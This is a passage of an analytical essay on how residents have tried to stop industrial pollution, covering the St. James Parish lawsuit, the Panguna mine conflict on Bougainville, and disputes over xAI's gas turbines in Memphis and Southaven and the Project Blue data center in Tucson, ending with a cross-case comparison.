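Rise St. James, Inclusive Louisiana and Mount Triumph Baptist Church sued St. James Parish in 2023, accusing it of steering polluting plants toward Black residents for more than 50 years, in violation of the constitutional amendments that abolished slavery and guaranteed equal protection. They asked for a halt to new plants and expansions in the parish's two majority-Black districts but did not seek to close existing plants.

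Judge Carl Barbier dismissed the case in 2023, but an appeals court overturned him and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. When the parish again asked him to dismiss it, its lawyer Danielle Borel argued, correctly under equal protection law, that harming one group more than another is not enough to prove intentional discrimination. She also said of the parish's officials, "They couldn't protect everyone, or there would be no industry." She was acknowledging that somebody had to bear the harm, and the lawsuit was about how the parish had chosen who would.

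On 9 February 2026 Barbier allowed every claim to proceed. The residents still have to prove them, but they can now demand documents and question officials under oath about why they approved each plant. If the residents win, they would have a way to block new plants regardless of who runs the EPA, but the 28 plants already in their districts would stay.

Penalties for existing plants can be so small that few companies would change a process to avoid them. In November 2026 state regulators proposed to settle violations at Formosa's Baton Rouge complex, some of them decades old, for $80,000, according to WBRZ's *$80K settlement proposed over decades-old Formosa Plastics violations* (2026).

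The next large dispute is over a steel plant that Hyundai and its partner POSCO plan to build at Modeste in Ascension Parish. WWNO's *State Bond Commission approves $1.3B in tax-free bonds for Ascension Hyundai Steel* (2026) reports that state and parish officials signed at least 23 non-disclosure agreements related to the project. Opponents won a court order in May for the release of related records, but the parish appealed and has not released them. In another suit, over graves of enslaved people on former plantation land at the site, residents complain that nobody consulted them. Legal Newsline's *Suits* quotes the head of the state's development agency, who says that the agency followed the law and that the plaintiffs are limiting opportunities for the people they claim to champion.

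Secrecy has kept residents from acting when a plant is cheapest to stop. In September 2026 Hyundai still lacked its state air permit and a federal permit for its dock, but it had broken ground and the state had approved $1.3 billion in bonds. Refusing the permits would become more expensive as the company builds.

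## Panguna: a mine that residents closed by force

Panguna is an open-pit copper and gold mine in the mountains of Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea. It was one of the largest copper mines in the world from 1972 until 1989, when local men who had blown up its power line forced it to close. Regan writes in *Bougainville*, an account of how the conflict began, that no other community has closed a large mine for the long term through violence. The people around Panguna had first tried protests, negotiations and a lawsuit, as residents later did in Louisiana. Their attacks stopped the dumping of waste into the rivers, but a war of about ten years followed, and the waste is still there.

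### How the money was divided

Bougainville Copper, a subsidiary of the mining group now called Rio Tinto, ran the mine under a 1967 agreement with Australia, the colonial power. Papua New Guinea was due to become independent, and Kansan Uutiset's *Bougainvillessa toivotaan Pangunan kaivoksen uutta kukoistusta* describes the mine as a source of income for the new country. The mine produced about 3 million tonnes of copper, 306 tonnes of gold and 784 tonnes of silver in 17 years, according to 24sata's *Hoće li svijet uskoro dobiti novu državu* (2026). The metal was worth about 5.2 billion kina, the national currency, and made up about 44 per cent of the country's exports. The mine also supplied about 17 per cent of the government's domestic revenue.

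Company figures show who received the cash that was left after operating costs:

| Recipient, 1972–1989 | Million kina | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National government (taxes, duties and dividends) | 1,078 | 61.5% |
| Private shareholders, mainly Rio Tinto | 577 | 32.9% |
| Provincial government | 75 | 4.3% |
| Landowners | 24 | 1.4% |

Internazionale's *Bonifica a Bougainville* (2026) reports that Rio Tinto earned $2 billion from the mine and that 1 per cent of this went to local people. The $2 billion is probably the total in the table, converted to dollars. If so, the national government received nearly twice as much of it as the company's private shareholders. The government that was supposed to regulate the mine therefore had more to lose from closing it than anyone else.

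The company paid a royalty of 1.25 per cent on its exports, and landowners received a twentieth of that, or about 63 cents for every thousand dollars of exports. Most of the 24 million kina was compensation for lost land and damage.

### Waste in the Kawerong and the Jaba

Less than 1 per cent of the ore was copper. Mills ground the rock to powder and mixed it with water and chemicals that made the copper minerals float, so workers could skim them off. The rest, called tailings, went into the Kawerong River as wet sand and silt. The Kawerong carried the tailings into the Jaba, which flows to the island's west coast.

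The mine sent about 100,000 tonnes of tailings a day downstream, according to the Greek site newmoney's *Rio Tinto*. Over 17 years that is about 620 million tonnes, or about 200 tonnes for every tonne of copper. Waste rock that the company tipped into the valley brought the total close to a billion tonnes. The rivers could not carry it all to the sea. Their beds rose, they spread over gardens and forest, and the waste buried whole villages. Rain and air also reacted with sulfides in the waste rock to form acid, which dissolved copper and washed it into the water.

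Kansan Uutiset reports that the operator signed agreements in 1971 and 1987 to protect and restore land affected by tailings but took no effective action. By the late 1980s the company was building a pipeline to take the tailings to the coast. The pipeline would have diverted further waste from the rivers to the bay, but the mine closed before it came into use.

### From survey pegs to stolen explosives

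Under colonial law the minerals belonged to the state, but the villagers believed that their clans, which pass land down through women, owned whatever lay beneath their land. One of them, Teori Tau, took the question to Australia's High Court in 1969 and lost. That August, police used batons and tear gas against villagers at Rorovana, many of them women, who were trying to stop surveyors from marking out land for the mine's port. The company then offered better terms for the land, but the mine went ahead.

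Leaders in Bougainville declared independence on 1 September 1975, two weeks before Papua New Guinea became independent. No country recognized them, and in 1976 they settled for a provincial government. The mining agreement was due for review every seven years, but the national and provincial governments could not agree on the terms of the 1981 review, and it never took place.

In 1987 younger landowners accused the older leaders of keeping compensation from the rest of the community. They chose new leaders, Perpetua Serero and Francis Ona, who had worked for the mine as a surveyor. The following year the group demanded 10 billion kina in compensation, half of the mine's profits, and the transfer of the mine to local ownership within five years.

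The government commissioned an environmental review from Applied Geology Associates, a New Zealand consultancy. In November 1988 the consultants told a meeting of landowners that the mine had severely damaged the rivers, but that they had found no evidence its chemicals were causing the illnesses and the losses of crops and wildlife that people blamed on it. Ona called the review a whitewash and walked out. Within days his group had stolen explosives from the company, burned some of its buildings and brought down pylons on its power line.

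The consultants may have been right about poisoning. A much larger study published in 2024 also found that most local drinking water and food posed a low risk, although far less copper was seeping from the waste by then. But a family whose garden lay under tailings had lost its food supply whether or not the tailings were toxic.

The company repaired the line and restarted the mine, but the attacks resumed. The company stopped production on 15 May 1989, and its last staff left the island early in 1990.

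### Why one power line was enough

The mine's mills, pumps and electric shovels ran on electricity from a power station at Loloho, on the east coast. The power line crossed steep, forested mountains, and knocking down a single pylon cut off the whole mine because there was no second route. Each day without production cost an average of about 840,000 kina in lost output.

The attackers needed only a few people and some explosives. They knew the terrain, and villagers sheltered them. The defenders had to guard the repair crews and constantly watch every pylon, while the attackers could choose any unguarded point. Sending more soldiers did not solve the problem, and the soldiers' violence toward villagers brought Ona new recruits. The landowners would have had less power in an ordinary strike, because most of the mine's workers came from elsewhere. This case does not settle whether residents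 could still physically disrupt an automated industry.

Sabotage was much more effective at stopping the mine than at winning concessions. Ona's group demanded 10 billion kina, equal to 97 years of the cash in the table, which averaged about 103 million kina a year. The figure may have been an opening bid, but no owner would have paid anything close to it to keep the mine. An owner would also want some assurance that the attacks would stop, which became harder to give as more armed groups joined in. In September 1989 gunmen killed John Bika, a provincial minister who had worked on a compromise, shortly before the two sides were due to sign a deal. Nobody on Bougainville could promise to end the attacks in return for concessions, the way a court can lift an injunction once the owner complies.

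### The blockade and the death toll

By then Ona's followers had formed the Bougainville Revolutionary Army and were fighting for independence. Government forces withdrew in 1990 and blockaded the island, which cut supplies of food and medicine. Many clinics were destroyed, and tens of thousands of people fled their homes. Bougainvilleans also fought one another, and some fought alongside government troops when they returned. Fighting ended with a truce in 1997 and a ceasefire in 1998. A peace agreement in 2001 gave Bougainville autonomy and provided for a referendum on independence.

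The Human Rights Law Centre (2025), an Australian group that represents people living near the mine, estimates that up to 15,000 people died. 24sata gives 15,000 to 20,000 deaths, most of them civilians, and Hunt, in *PNG court quashes Panguna mine class action against Rio Tinto*, gives 20,000. Bougainville had roughly 160,000 people when the war began, so by these estimates about one person in ten died.

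The large death tolls are estimates, because no authority recorded deaths across the island. Combat probably killed far fewer people, perhaps in the low thousands, so these totals depend on how many died for lack of food and medicine. If the blockade had added ten deaths a year for every thousand people on the island, it would have killed 1,600 people a year, or about 11,000 in seven years. That is possible, but it assumes that the whole island suffered equally, and the government gradually let supplies into the areas it regained. The total of 15,000 is therefore better read as an upper estimate than an established figure.

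### Pollution, money or independence

Regan (2018) finds that Bougainvilleans were widely discussing secession from the late 1960s, several years before the first tailings reached the Kawerong, so pollution can't have created the wish for independence. But he finds that they were reacting largely to Australia's decision to allow the mine. Many objected to losing their land and to outsiders making the decision.

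Regan (2014) argues in *Bougainville* that the war's origins were much more complex than a dispute over how to share the mine's revenue. The abstract of his later work, which Bougainville News (2018) carried, traces the conflict to a broad coalition of Bougainvillean groups rather than to the young Panguna landowners alone. Most people in this coalition did not live beside the polluted rivers and had no claim to compensation.

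The damage to land and rivers helps explain why the revolt started at Panguna, and the rejected environmental review came just before the first attacks. But without the older demand for independence and the violence of the police and army, the conflict would probably have remained a dispute between a company and its neighbors, as at Ashio. The damage is also hard to separate from the argument about revenue, because landowners were being asked to give up their rivers for 1.4 per cent of the proceeds.

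### The rivers since 1989

Closing the mine ended the discharge at once, which none of the court orders at Ducktown had achieved. Copper seeping from the waste rock has since fallen by about 90 per cent, according to the legacy impact assessment published in December 2024. Tetra Tech Coffey, an environmental consultancy, carried out the assessment, and Rio Tinto paid for most of it. It covers only the effects since 1989, so it can't show how the mine affected people's health while it was running.

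The Human Rights Law Centre's *Landmark investigation into former Rio Tinto Panguna mine confirms major environmental damage* reports that tailings still lie along the river all the way to the sea, and that the river will not return to its earlier state by itself for at least 100 years. Quicksand makes some crossings dangerous, and floods cut villages off from clinics and schools. Two sections of an old levee could collapse, affecting about 80 households. The investigation's consultants found that the community drinking water they sampled was safe from mine chemicals, except where people drank from the pit or the main river.

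More recent damage came in 2017, when built-up tailings pushed the Jaba into a different course through the Konaviru wetland, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Early environmental report on Rio Tinto's former Panguna mine highlights clear risks*. People who hunted, fished and gathered palm leaves for their houses in the wetland can no longer do so.

The forced closure made this worse. Bougainville Copper could have stabilized the waste and removed chemicals during a planned closure, but it fled, and the war kept engineers out for years. Rio Tinto still had not cleaned up long after the peace agreement. In 2016 it gave its 53.8 per cent stake to the governments of Bougainville and Papua New Guinea and denied responsibility for the damage.

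### Remedy talks and a failed class action

In 2020, 156 residents complained to the Australian National Contact Point (AusNCP), a government body that mediates disputes under international guidelines for business. It can't order companies to act, but the talks led Rio Tinto to pay for the assessment. Repairs began slowly, and by March 2026 Bougainville Copper had demolished three unsafe walls, according to AusNCP's *Update Statement* (2026).

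In November 2026 Rio Tinto committed $250 million to a fund for the rivers and for social programs, and described the payment as voluntary. More than 25,000 people live around and downstream of the mine (RNZ, 2024), so the fund amounts to less than $10,000 per person, or about 25 cents per tonne of waste. The parties have not settled how the fund will work or what it will pay for first. Still, Deanna Kemp, who studies mining at the University of Queensland, told the New York Times that nobody had attempted a cleanup of this size without legal pressure.

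Rio Tinto had non-legal reasons to settle. A few months before the residents complained, it had blown up ancient Aboriginal rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Australia, and the outcry forced out its chief executive. Judging from the timing, this probably made it hard for the company to ignore Panguna.

Residents had won nothing in court. American judges dismissed an earlier case for lack of jurisdiction. In May 2024 Martin Miriori, a local leader, began a class action in Papua New Guinea against Rio Tinto and Bougainville Copper, and about 5,000 people joined. In *Miriori v Rio Tinto Ltd* (2025), Justice Anis of the National Court dismissed the case without ruling on whether the mine had harmed anyone. He found that Miriori had not shown he was entitled to represent the others, and that the Sydney firm Miriori had hired had no lawyers qualified to practice in the country.

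The judge also objected that an outside investor was paying for the case in return for a share of any award. An old English rule forbids this, and it still applies in Papua New Guinea, though England has relaxed it. The rule is meant to stop investors from taking over other people's disputes for profit, but few villagers could pay for such a case themselves. Poor farmers at Ducktown had dealt with the same lack of money by hiring lawyers for a share of the winnings. Miriori's backers have said they will fund an appeal.

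### The plan to reopen the mine

In the 2019 referendum, almost 98 per cent of voters chose independence. The result was not binding, and ratification requires the votes of 89 of the 118 members of Papua New Guinea's parliament. Bougainville's leaders plan to declare independence on 1 September 2030, and they want the mine to help pay for it.

Their president, Ishmael Toroama, was a commander in the army that fought to keep Panguna closed. Although his government owns most of Bougainville Copper, in June 2026 it suspended the company's exploration license and gave a 25-year mining license to a new firm that it controls with local landowners. Blades (2026), in *Bougainville Copper Limited takes stock after Panguna licence setback*, reports Toroama's assurance that landowners will keep their rights to compensation and royalties and have a stronger ownership stake. The government's partner is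 Lloyds Metals, an Indian company.

The ground still holds an estimated 5.3 million tonnes of copper and 19.3 million ounces of gold. Стандарт's *Гигантска медна мина за 160 млрд. долара се събужда* values the metal at about $160 billion but notes that nobody has shown how much would be profitable to extract. Lloyds is allowed to carry out studies and preparatory work but needs further permits to build or mine. In September 2026 attackers assaulted staff and destroyed equipment at the mining camp. Toroama said the attack would not change the government's plans, according to The Straits Times' *Attack hits Panguna camp as Bougainville backs copper mine restart*.

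The people who would decide on production now live on the same island as those who would bear the harm, and some landowners would own part of the mine. That should give residents more influence than they had in the 1970s. But a newly independent Bougainville would need the mine's revenue much as Papua New Guinea did in 1975. Devpolicy Blog's *The Panguna lawsuit* (2024) estimates that at most about 15,000 people live downstream, which is only 4 per cent of Bougainville's population.

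## Memphis and Tucson: residents and the power and water demands of AI data centers

Landowners at Panguna stopped a mine by cutting its only power line. Electricity is also central to disputes over AI data centers, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run AI models. In these disputes, residents have instead relied on permits, lawsuits and control of water. In South Memphis, Tennessee, and neighboring Southaven, Mississippi, Elon Musk's company xAI ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits after regulators said it didn't need them. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council refused in August 2025 to annex the site of a data center called Project Blue. The refusal deprived the developer of its water supply but did not stop the project.

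The conflicts in Memphis and Tucson are among people, over an industry that people own, and they aren't examples of machines displacing humans. The data centers are too new for anyone to have shown lasting damage from them, so neither place is yet a sacrifice zone because of them. South Memphis may well have been one already because of its older industry.

### Why a data center brings its own power plant

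A large AI data center can use as much electricity as a city. A utility may need years to build the lines and substations to supply it, but a trailer-mounted gas turbine can be running within weeks. The Memphis chamber of commerce announced xAI's first data center there, Colossus 1, in June 2024, and by August turbines were burning gas beside it. Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* described them as a stopgap until the site could draw power from the grid. For a company racing its competitors, a large part of the cost of abatement, A in the inequality w × H > A, is the time it loses waiting for filters and permits.

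In a turbine's flame, nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine:

N₂ + O₂ → 2 NO

Some of this gas then turns into nitrogen dioxide, and the two together are called nitrogen oxides. They irritate the airways, and in sunlight they react with organic vapors to form ozone, often miles downwind. Turbines also release fine particles, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Operators can remove most of the nitrogen oxides by selective catalytic reduction, in which ammonia reacts with them on a catalyst in the exhaust:

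4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

A simpler method is to inject water, which cools the flame so that less of the gas forms.

Under the US Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a stationary plant that could emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year. To get one, it must model the plant's effect on the surrounding air and install the best available controls, and the public can comment. Separate rules cover cars, trucks and other mobile sources. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, let xAI run its turbines for up to 364 days without a permit. Mississippi's regulator later exempted the Southaven turbines because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than 12 months.

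An exemption of this kind makes sense for a generator that keeps a hospital open after a storm, but is harder to defend for a power plant made of many such generators. Federal rules count a turbine as stationary unless it moves while it works, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. Mississippi's list of exemptions also has none for temporary equipment, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that began the lawsuit against xAI by the NAACP, a civil-rights organization.

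### Boxtown and the first turbines

Colossus 1 stands in an industrial park in southwest Memphis, near factories, a gas-fired power station and Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood founded by formerly enslaved people. Boxtown's residents had helped defeat a proposed oil pipeline in 2021, so they already knew how to organize. But they had fought the pipeline before it was built, whereas the turbines were running within weeks of the data center's announcement.

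The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law group, asked the county for xAI's permit applications and learned on 1 August 2024 that there were none, according to its *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024). *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center* (De Chant, 2025) reported that the group later counted as many as 35 turbines, which could produce 421 megawatts. In April 2025, Mayor Paul Young said that only 15 were running and that the company was storing the rest. The law center's aerial thermal images showed heat coming from 33.

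xAI applied for a permit six months after it had started the turbines. In June 2025 the NAACP gave notice that it would sue, and on 2 July the county approved 15 turbines with catalytic controls. The company removed the other 20. The threat of a lawsuit may have hastened this, but the site had also begun to receive more power from the grid, which would have made some turbines unnecessary anyway. Environmental groups appealed against the permit to the county's air pollution board.

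xAI responded mostly with economic arguments. The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company* reported that xAI pointed to millions of dollars in local taxes and hundreds of jobs. The company was also spending $35 million on a substation and $80 million on a wastewater recycling plant, which would reduce its demand for the drinking water under Memphis. The Greater Memphis Chamber called the 15 turbines an emergency backup and praised the county for balancing growth with the environment. The city council set aside a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI for neighborhoods within five miles. None of these real benefits required the company to run turbines without pollution controls.

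### Emissions, air and illness

| Turbines | Nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 in Memphis, with controls | 87 | County permit |
| 27 in Southaven, April 2026 | About 1,700 | NAACP |
| 69 in Southaven, October 2026 | More than 5,000 | NAACP |

The first figure comes from *Primary documents*, an anonymous online collection that quotes the permit, and the last comes from IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. All three are estimates of what the turbines could release in a year, so actual emissions may be much lower if some turbines are idle.

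Even so, emission controls appear to make a large difference. The 27 turbines in Southaven included 14 of the same model as those in Memphis, with the same type of control. If these performed as the Memphis permit assumes, they would emit about 81 tons a year together. The other 13, which had only water injection, would emit the remaining 1,620 tons, or about 125 tons each. Each would therefore emit some twenty times as much as one of the 14, although it is less than twice as powerful.

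Measurements of the air near Colossus 1 are sparse. In June 2025 a contractor hired by the city sampled the air at three places on two days, and the city reported that none of the ten pollutants tested had reached a dangerous level. This is some evidence against an immediate hazard on those days, but two days can't establish a yearly average, and the results depend on the wind. The Southern Environmental Law Center also objected that the tests left out ozone.

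*Time* magazine reported in August 2025 that researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had used satellite data to find that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near xAI's Memphis data center were 79 per cent higher than before it opened. Satellites measure the gas in the whole column of air below them, not the concentration people breathe at ground level, and peaks vary more than averages. Traffic and the neighboring power station also emit nitrogen dioxide. The finding is a good reason to put monitors on the ground, but it doesn't establish how much of the increase came from xAI.

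Evidence of harm to health is weaker still. The law center says residents near Colossus 1 faced a cancer risk four times the national average before xAI arrived, so xAI did not cause that risk. Ozone around Memphis also exceeded the federal standard before the Southaven turbines arrived. Whether or not the turbines have damaged anyone's lungs, two nearby residents have lost some of the use of their homes. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* describes Krystal Polk, who has asthma and lived across the street from the plant. She emptied a house that had been in her family for generations and gave up her plan to retire there. A nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs to sleep.

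Nobody has publicly shown that the turbines made a particular person ill or raised the local rate of asthma. But many studies link fine particles and ozone to illness and early death, so adding either to already polluted air probably does some harm, even if the harm is too small to detect in one neighborhood's hospital records.

### A power plant across the state line

xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, gets its power from Southaven, about a mile away in Mississippi. On 25 July 2025 the company emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about its plans for the site. The department replied four days later that it considered the turbines mobile and temporary, and the first three arrived on 1 August. By 18 December there were 27, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, and in 2026 the number rose to 69. There are homes within half a mile of the plant and an elementary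 school about a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*.

In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines, despite strong opposition at public meetings. Environmental groups appealed. On 14 April the NAACP sued over the temporary turbines under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the temporary turbines during the case.

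The state then set a timetable for removing the turbines. Its order of 30 July let 13 of them run past their original 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months, according to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. The company, by then part of Musk's SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, said all of them would be gone by July 2027. It also agreed to monitor emissions, according to Hardiman's *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant* (2026). Environmental groups objected that the order allowed another year of illegal pollution. The order gave residents an end date, though the date also suited the company, whose permanent plant was under construction.

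### Washington tries to end the lawsuit

In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) asked the court to let it join the NAACP's case and to have the case dismissed. It argued that the federal government controls enforcement of the Clean Air Act, and that the data center mattered to national security because the armed forces used xAI's chatbot, Grok, in operations against Iran. Until then, a private lawsuit had seemed safe from the kind of political reversal that ended the federal case against Denka in Louisiana.

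The government was reasonably concerned that private lawsuits can conflict with national policy, but the law already bars such a suit when a government is diligently pursuing its own case over the same violation. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* points out that the department barely explained how this rule could let it block a suit when it was pursuing no case of its own. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case but refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress had meant people to be able to sue even when state and federal authorities chose not to enforce the law.

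On 30 October the judge rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss the NAACP's suit, ruling that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency had said in January that such turbines were not exempt. The ruling removed the company's main defense but did not require it to stop anything, and in early November the judge had not yet decided on the request for an injunction.

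Mississippi's regulator replied that it was not a party to the case and was not bound by the ruling (La Nación, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). On 30 November the federal government was asking for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

Delay helps xAI, as it helped the smelters at Ducktown. If the case lasts beyond July 2027, the temporary turbines should be gone, and the court will mainly have the fine left to decide. According to the NAACP's complaint, the maximum penalty is $124,426 for each day of violation, or about $45 million for a full year. xAI has announced an investment of $20 billion in Southaven, more than 400 times as much. A fine of that size would probably cost the company less than waiting for a permit, whereas an early injunction could have stopped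 the turbines.

### What Tucson's vote could block

In June 2025, Pima County agreed to sell land outside Tucson to Beale Infrastructure, the developer of a planned data center called Project Blue, and to rezone it. Beale wanted the city to annex the site so that it could use city water, mainly treated wastewater, for cooling. Hundreds of residents joined the No Desert Data Center Coalition and packed public meetings. On 6 August, the city council voted unanimously against any involvement in the project.

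The vote gave residents control of one thing the developer needed, but the county owned the land and a private utility supplies electricity under state regulation. Beale therefore redesigned the project and, in a new agreement with the county in December, promised to cool the computers with air and a closed loop of water refilled only every several years. The county completed the land sale on Christmas Eve. Arizona's attorney general, the city and local organizers asked the state to reconsider the project's electricity agreement. A judge rejected the coalition's claim that the county had hidden the purpose of the rezoning. Construction was under way by April 2026, and Kunichoff (2026) reports in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that the developer still intended to finish in 2028.

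The concession on water was substantial. City officials had estimated that the original design would use about 1,900 acre-feet a year when fully built (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). Beale now expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, plus 3 to 9 for the first filling of the loop, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. But this will be groundwater from two new wells rather than treated wastewater, and the permits allow up to 96.5 acre-feet a year. Air cooling often needs more electricity, so saving water this way may add to pollution from power stations elsewhere.

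The city's control of water still affected the project during construction. In late April 2026 a contractor hauled city water to the site to keep down dust, and the city revoked the contractor's meter when it found out. Within days the county cited the contractor for dust, which the contractor blamed on losing the water, and work stopped temporarily. Residents had also complained that officials negotiated in secret. The county now limits how long new secrecy agreements with developers can last, but *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that an older agreement was still hiding another proposal.

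Opposition has ended projects elsewhere. Using press accounts, public records and project announcements, Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap, counted at least 25 American data centers that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition. Together, the projects in its January 2026 count would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. The count may miss projects that developers dropped quietly, and some of those it includes might have failed without the protests, since developers also abandon sites for lack of power or customers. Some may reappear in another town, as Shintech's project did after it left Convent. Project Blue was not canceled, despite the unanimous vote against it.

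### Different means in the two places

Tucson's residents learned of Project Blue before construction, while the developer still needed a public vote. In Memphis, xAI moved into an existing industrial site, and the health department's exemption removed the hearing at which residents could have objected. The city of Memphis had leverage because it owns the utility that supplies electricity, gas and water, but its leaders wanted the investment and used their control of the utility to attract the company. South Memphis residents had even less influence over Southaven, where regulators answered to Mississippi's government. But the Clean Air Act let them sue across the state line without waiting for Tennessee to sue on their behalf, as Georgia had done for its farmers against the copper smelters.

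Income and race alone don't explain the results. Marana, a suburb richer than Tucson, voted unanimously in January 2026 to rezone about 600 acres for another Beale data center, although it already barred the use of its drinking water for cooling. Southaven's population is about 39 per cent Black, a much smaller share than Boxtown's, yet its residents faced more turbines under a similar exemption. Race and poverty may still have influenced where Memphis put its heavy industry, as they did along the Mississippi in Louisiana, and xAI found a ready site in that industrial area.

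## What the cases and wider studies show about stopping the harm

The disputes in Memphis, Southaven and Tucson are still open, but most of the older ones have gone on long enough to compare. This table counts time from the first good evidence of harm, though in several places another starting date would be just as defensible.

| Place | Who decided | Residents' leverage | Outside help | From known harm to its end | What ended or reduced it |
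|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducktown | Two companies with distant investors | Damage suits | State of Georgia | About 15 years, in part | Threat of an injunction, sales of acid |
| Ashio | Furukawa, national government | Marches, publicity | A legislator, newspapers | 65 years for the smoke | New furnace and acid plant |
| Besshi | Sumitomo | Bargaining as a region | Minister and governor | 17 years to the contract | Seasonal limits, later gas treatment |
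| Minamata | Chisso, trade ministry | Sit-ins, later lawsuits | University doctors, later lawyers | 12 years | A cheaper process |
| Northern Aral Sea | Moscow, then Kazakhstan | Local officials | World Bank loan | About 40 years, in part | A dam |
| Southern Aral Sea | Moscow, then Uzbekistan | Almost none | Writers and scientists | Not ended | |
| La Oroya | Doe Run, Peru's government | Lawsuits | Human rights court | 10 years | Bankruptcy |
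| Taranto | Owners, Italian governments | Lawsuits | Italian and EU judges | 14 years | An injunction |
| Convent | Shintech | Permit challenges | Law students, EPA | Harm never began | Shintech chose another site |
| Diamond | Shell | Publicity | Reporters | 29 years to the buyout | Residents moved away |
| LaPlace | Denka | Petitions, publicity | EPA, until 2025 | 15 years | Rising costs, a bad market |
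| Panguna | Bougainville Copper, national government | Sabotage | Almost none | 17 years | Attacks on the power line |
| Memphis | xAI, county health department | Threat of a lawsuit | NAACP, environmental lawyers | 11 months to controls | Permit, power from the grid |
| Southaven | xAI, Mississippi's regulator | Lawsuit | NAACP, environmental lawyers | Not ended | |
| Tucson | Developer, Pima County | City water | Arizona's attorney general | Not yet operating | Redesign cut water use |

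In seven places (Ducktown, Besshi, Minamata, La Oroya, Taranto, LaPlace and Panguna), the harm took 10 to 17 years to end or fall, whether a court, a bankruptcy or explosives ended it. At La Oroya, that was long enough for a child to live through all the years when lead does the most damage.

### Payments, removals and closures

The outcomes counted as wins for residents differ in whether they reduce pollution. Abatement and closure reduce it, and prevention keeps a planned plant from opening. Relocation and compensation leave the pollution as it was, unless the payments are so large that cleaning up would cost the polluter less.

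Compensation was the most common result. Farmers near all three copper smelters received some, as did the patients at Minamata and the landowners at Panguna. It came with limits on production only at Besshi and in Tennessee Copper's agreement with Georgia. Elsewhere the payments were usually too small to change how the companies operated.

Closure stopped new releases at five places in the table but did not remove the mercury, lead and mine waste already there. Preventing a plant from being built avoids this problem, though the company may build it in another town, as Shintech did.

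### Six explanations

Proof of the cause, or attribution, helped most at Besshi, where Sumitomo's island smelter had no neighboring polluter to share the blame. This explanation fits the Aral Sea worst, because the planners had expected the lake to shrink. Proof removes an excuse, which matters only if the decision-maker needs one. In the inequality w × H > A, a larger H has no effect if w is zero. Chisso and Denka had reason to dispute the science because a court or regulator might act on it.

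Taranto is the best evidence that courts can stop the harm, because judges there shut down furnaces that the government wanted to keep. La Oroya is the strongest counterexample. Residents won in Peru's highest constitutional court and again in the Inter-American Court, but a bankruptcy did more for the air than either ruling. The difference was that the Italian judges could enforce their decisions and the Inter-American Court could not. Votes did less than lawsuits. Tucson's council voted unanimously against Project Blue, but this only kept the project from becoming a city water customer. People living beside a plant are a tiny minority in national elections, and a change of president ended the federal lawsuit over the plant at LaPlace.

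A powerful ally made the difference at Ducktown, where Georgia obtained limits on the smelters that Tennessee's farmers could not. Georgia could ask a court to close the smelters, and it had little to lose if they closed because the wages went to Tennessee. The farmers below Ashio also had allies, including much of the press and Tanaka, a member of parliament who could embarrass the government but had no power over the mine. That dispute ended with the government demolishing a village. An ally that shares in the plant's profits, as Peru and Papua New Guinea did through taxes, is much less useful.

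Dependence on the plant kept people quiet at Minamata, while the victims in Niigata, most of whom lived outside the factory town, sued first. The fishing towns of the Aral Sea got almost nothing from cotton, yet they fared worst, because the state depended on cotton and the towns had no power over the state. How much the decision-maker depends on the industry seems to matter at least as much as how much the residents do.

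The Aral Sea is also the best evidence that harm is easier to stop when abatement is cheap. The same irrigation system dried out both halves of the lake, and only the half that a single dam could save recovered. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two shores had different governments after 1991. La Oroya fits this pattern worst, since Doe Run left its acid plants unfinished even during a boom in metal prices. Someone still has to insist on cheap abatement when the decision-maker cares very little about the harm.

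Force closed the Panguna mine within months, though with a long war. Men cut down the pylons that carried its electricity, without which Bougainville Copper couldn't mine, and villagers sheltered them. At Minamata, fishermen stormed the factory in 1959 and smashed its offices, but Chisso could still make acetaldehyde, and the discharge went on for more than eight years. The fishermen also had the town against them.

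The low cost of stopping for the decision-maker explains more of the cases in the table than any other factor. Chisso's process was obsolete, Doe Run was bankrupt, Taranto's output had fallen by three-quarters, and Shintech had another site. Panguna is the clear exception, since it closed while profitable. But cost can't explain why Taranto's furnaces went out when the government was trying to keep them alight, or why the companies at Ducktown built acid plants when they did. Whether owners took an option they could already afford often depended on pressure.

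Fifteen cases can't establish which factors allow residents to stop the harm. Six factors that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations never occur in the table. Anyone who sorts the cases also knows how they ended, so it is easy to find leverage where residents won and overlook it where they lost. Studies of hundreds or thousands of places avoid some of these problems but have to use much cruder measures of power.

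### Choosing the town that won't object

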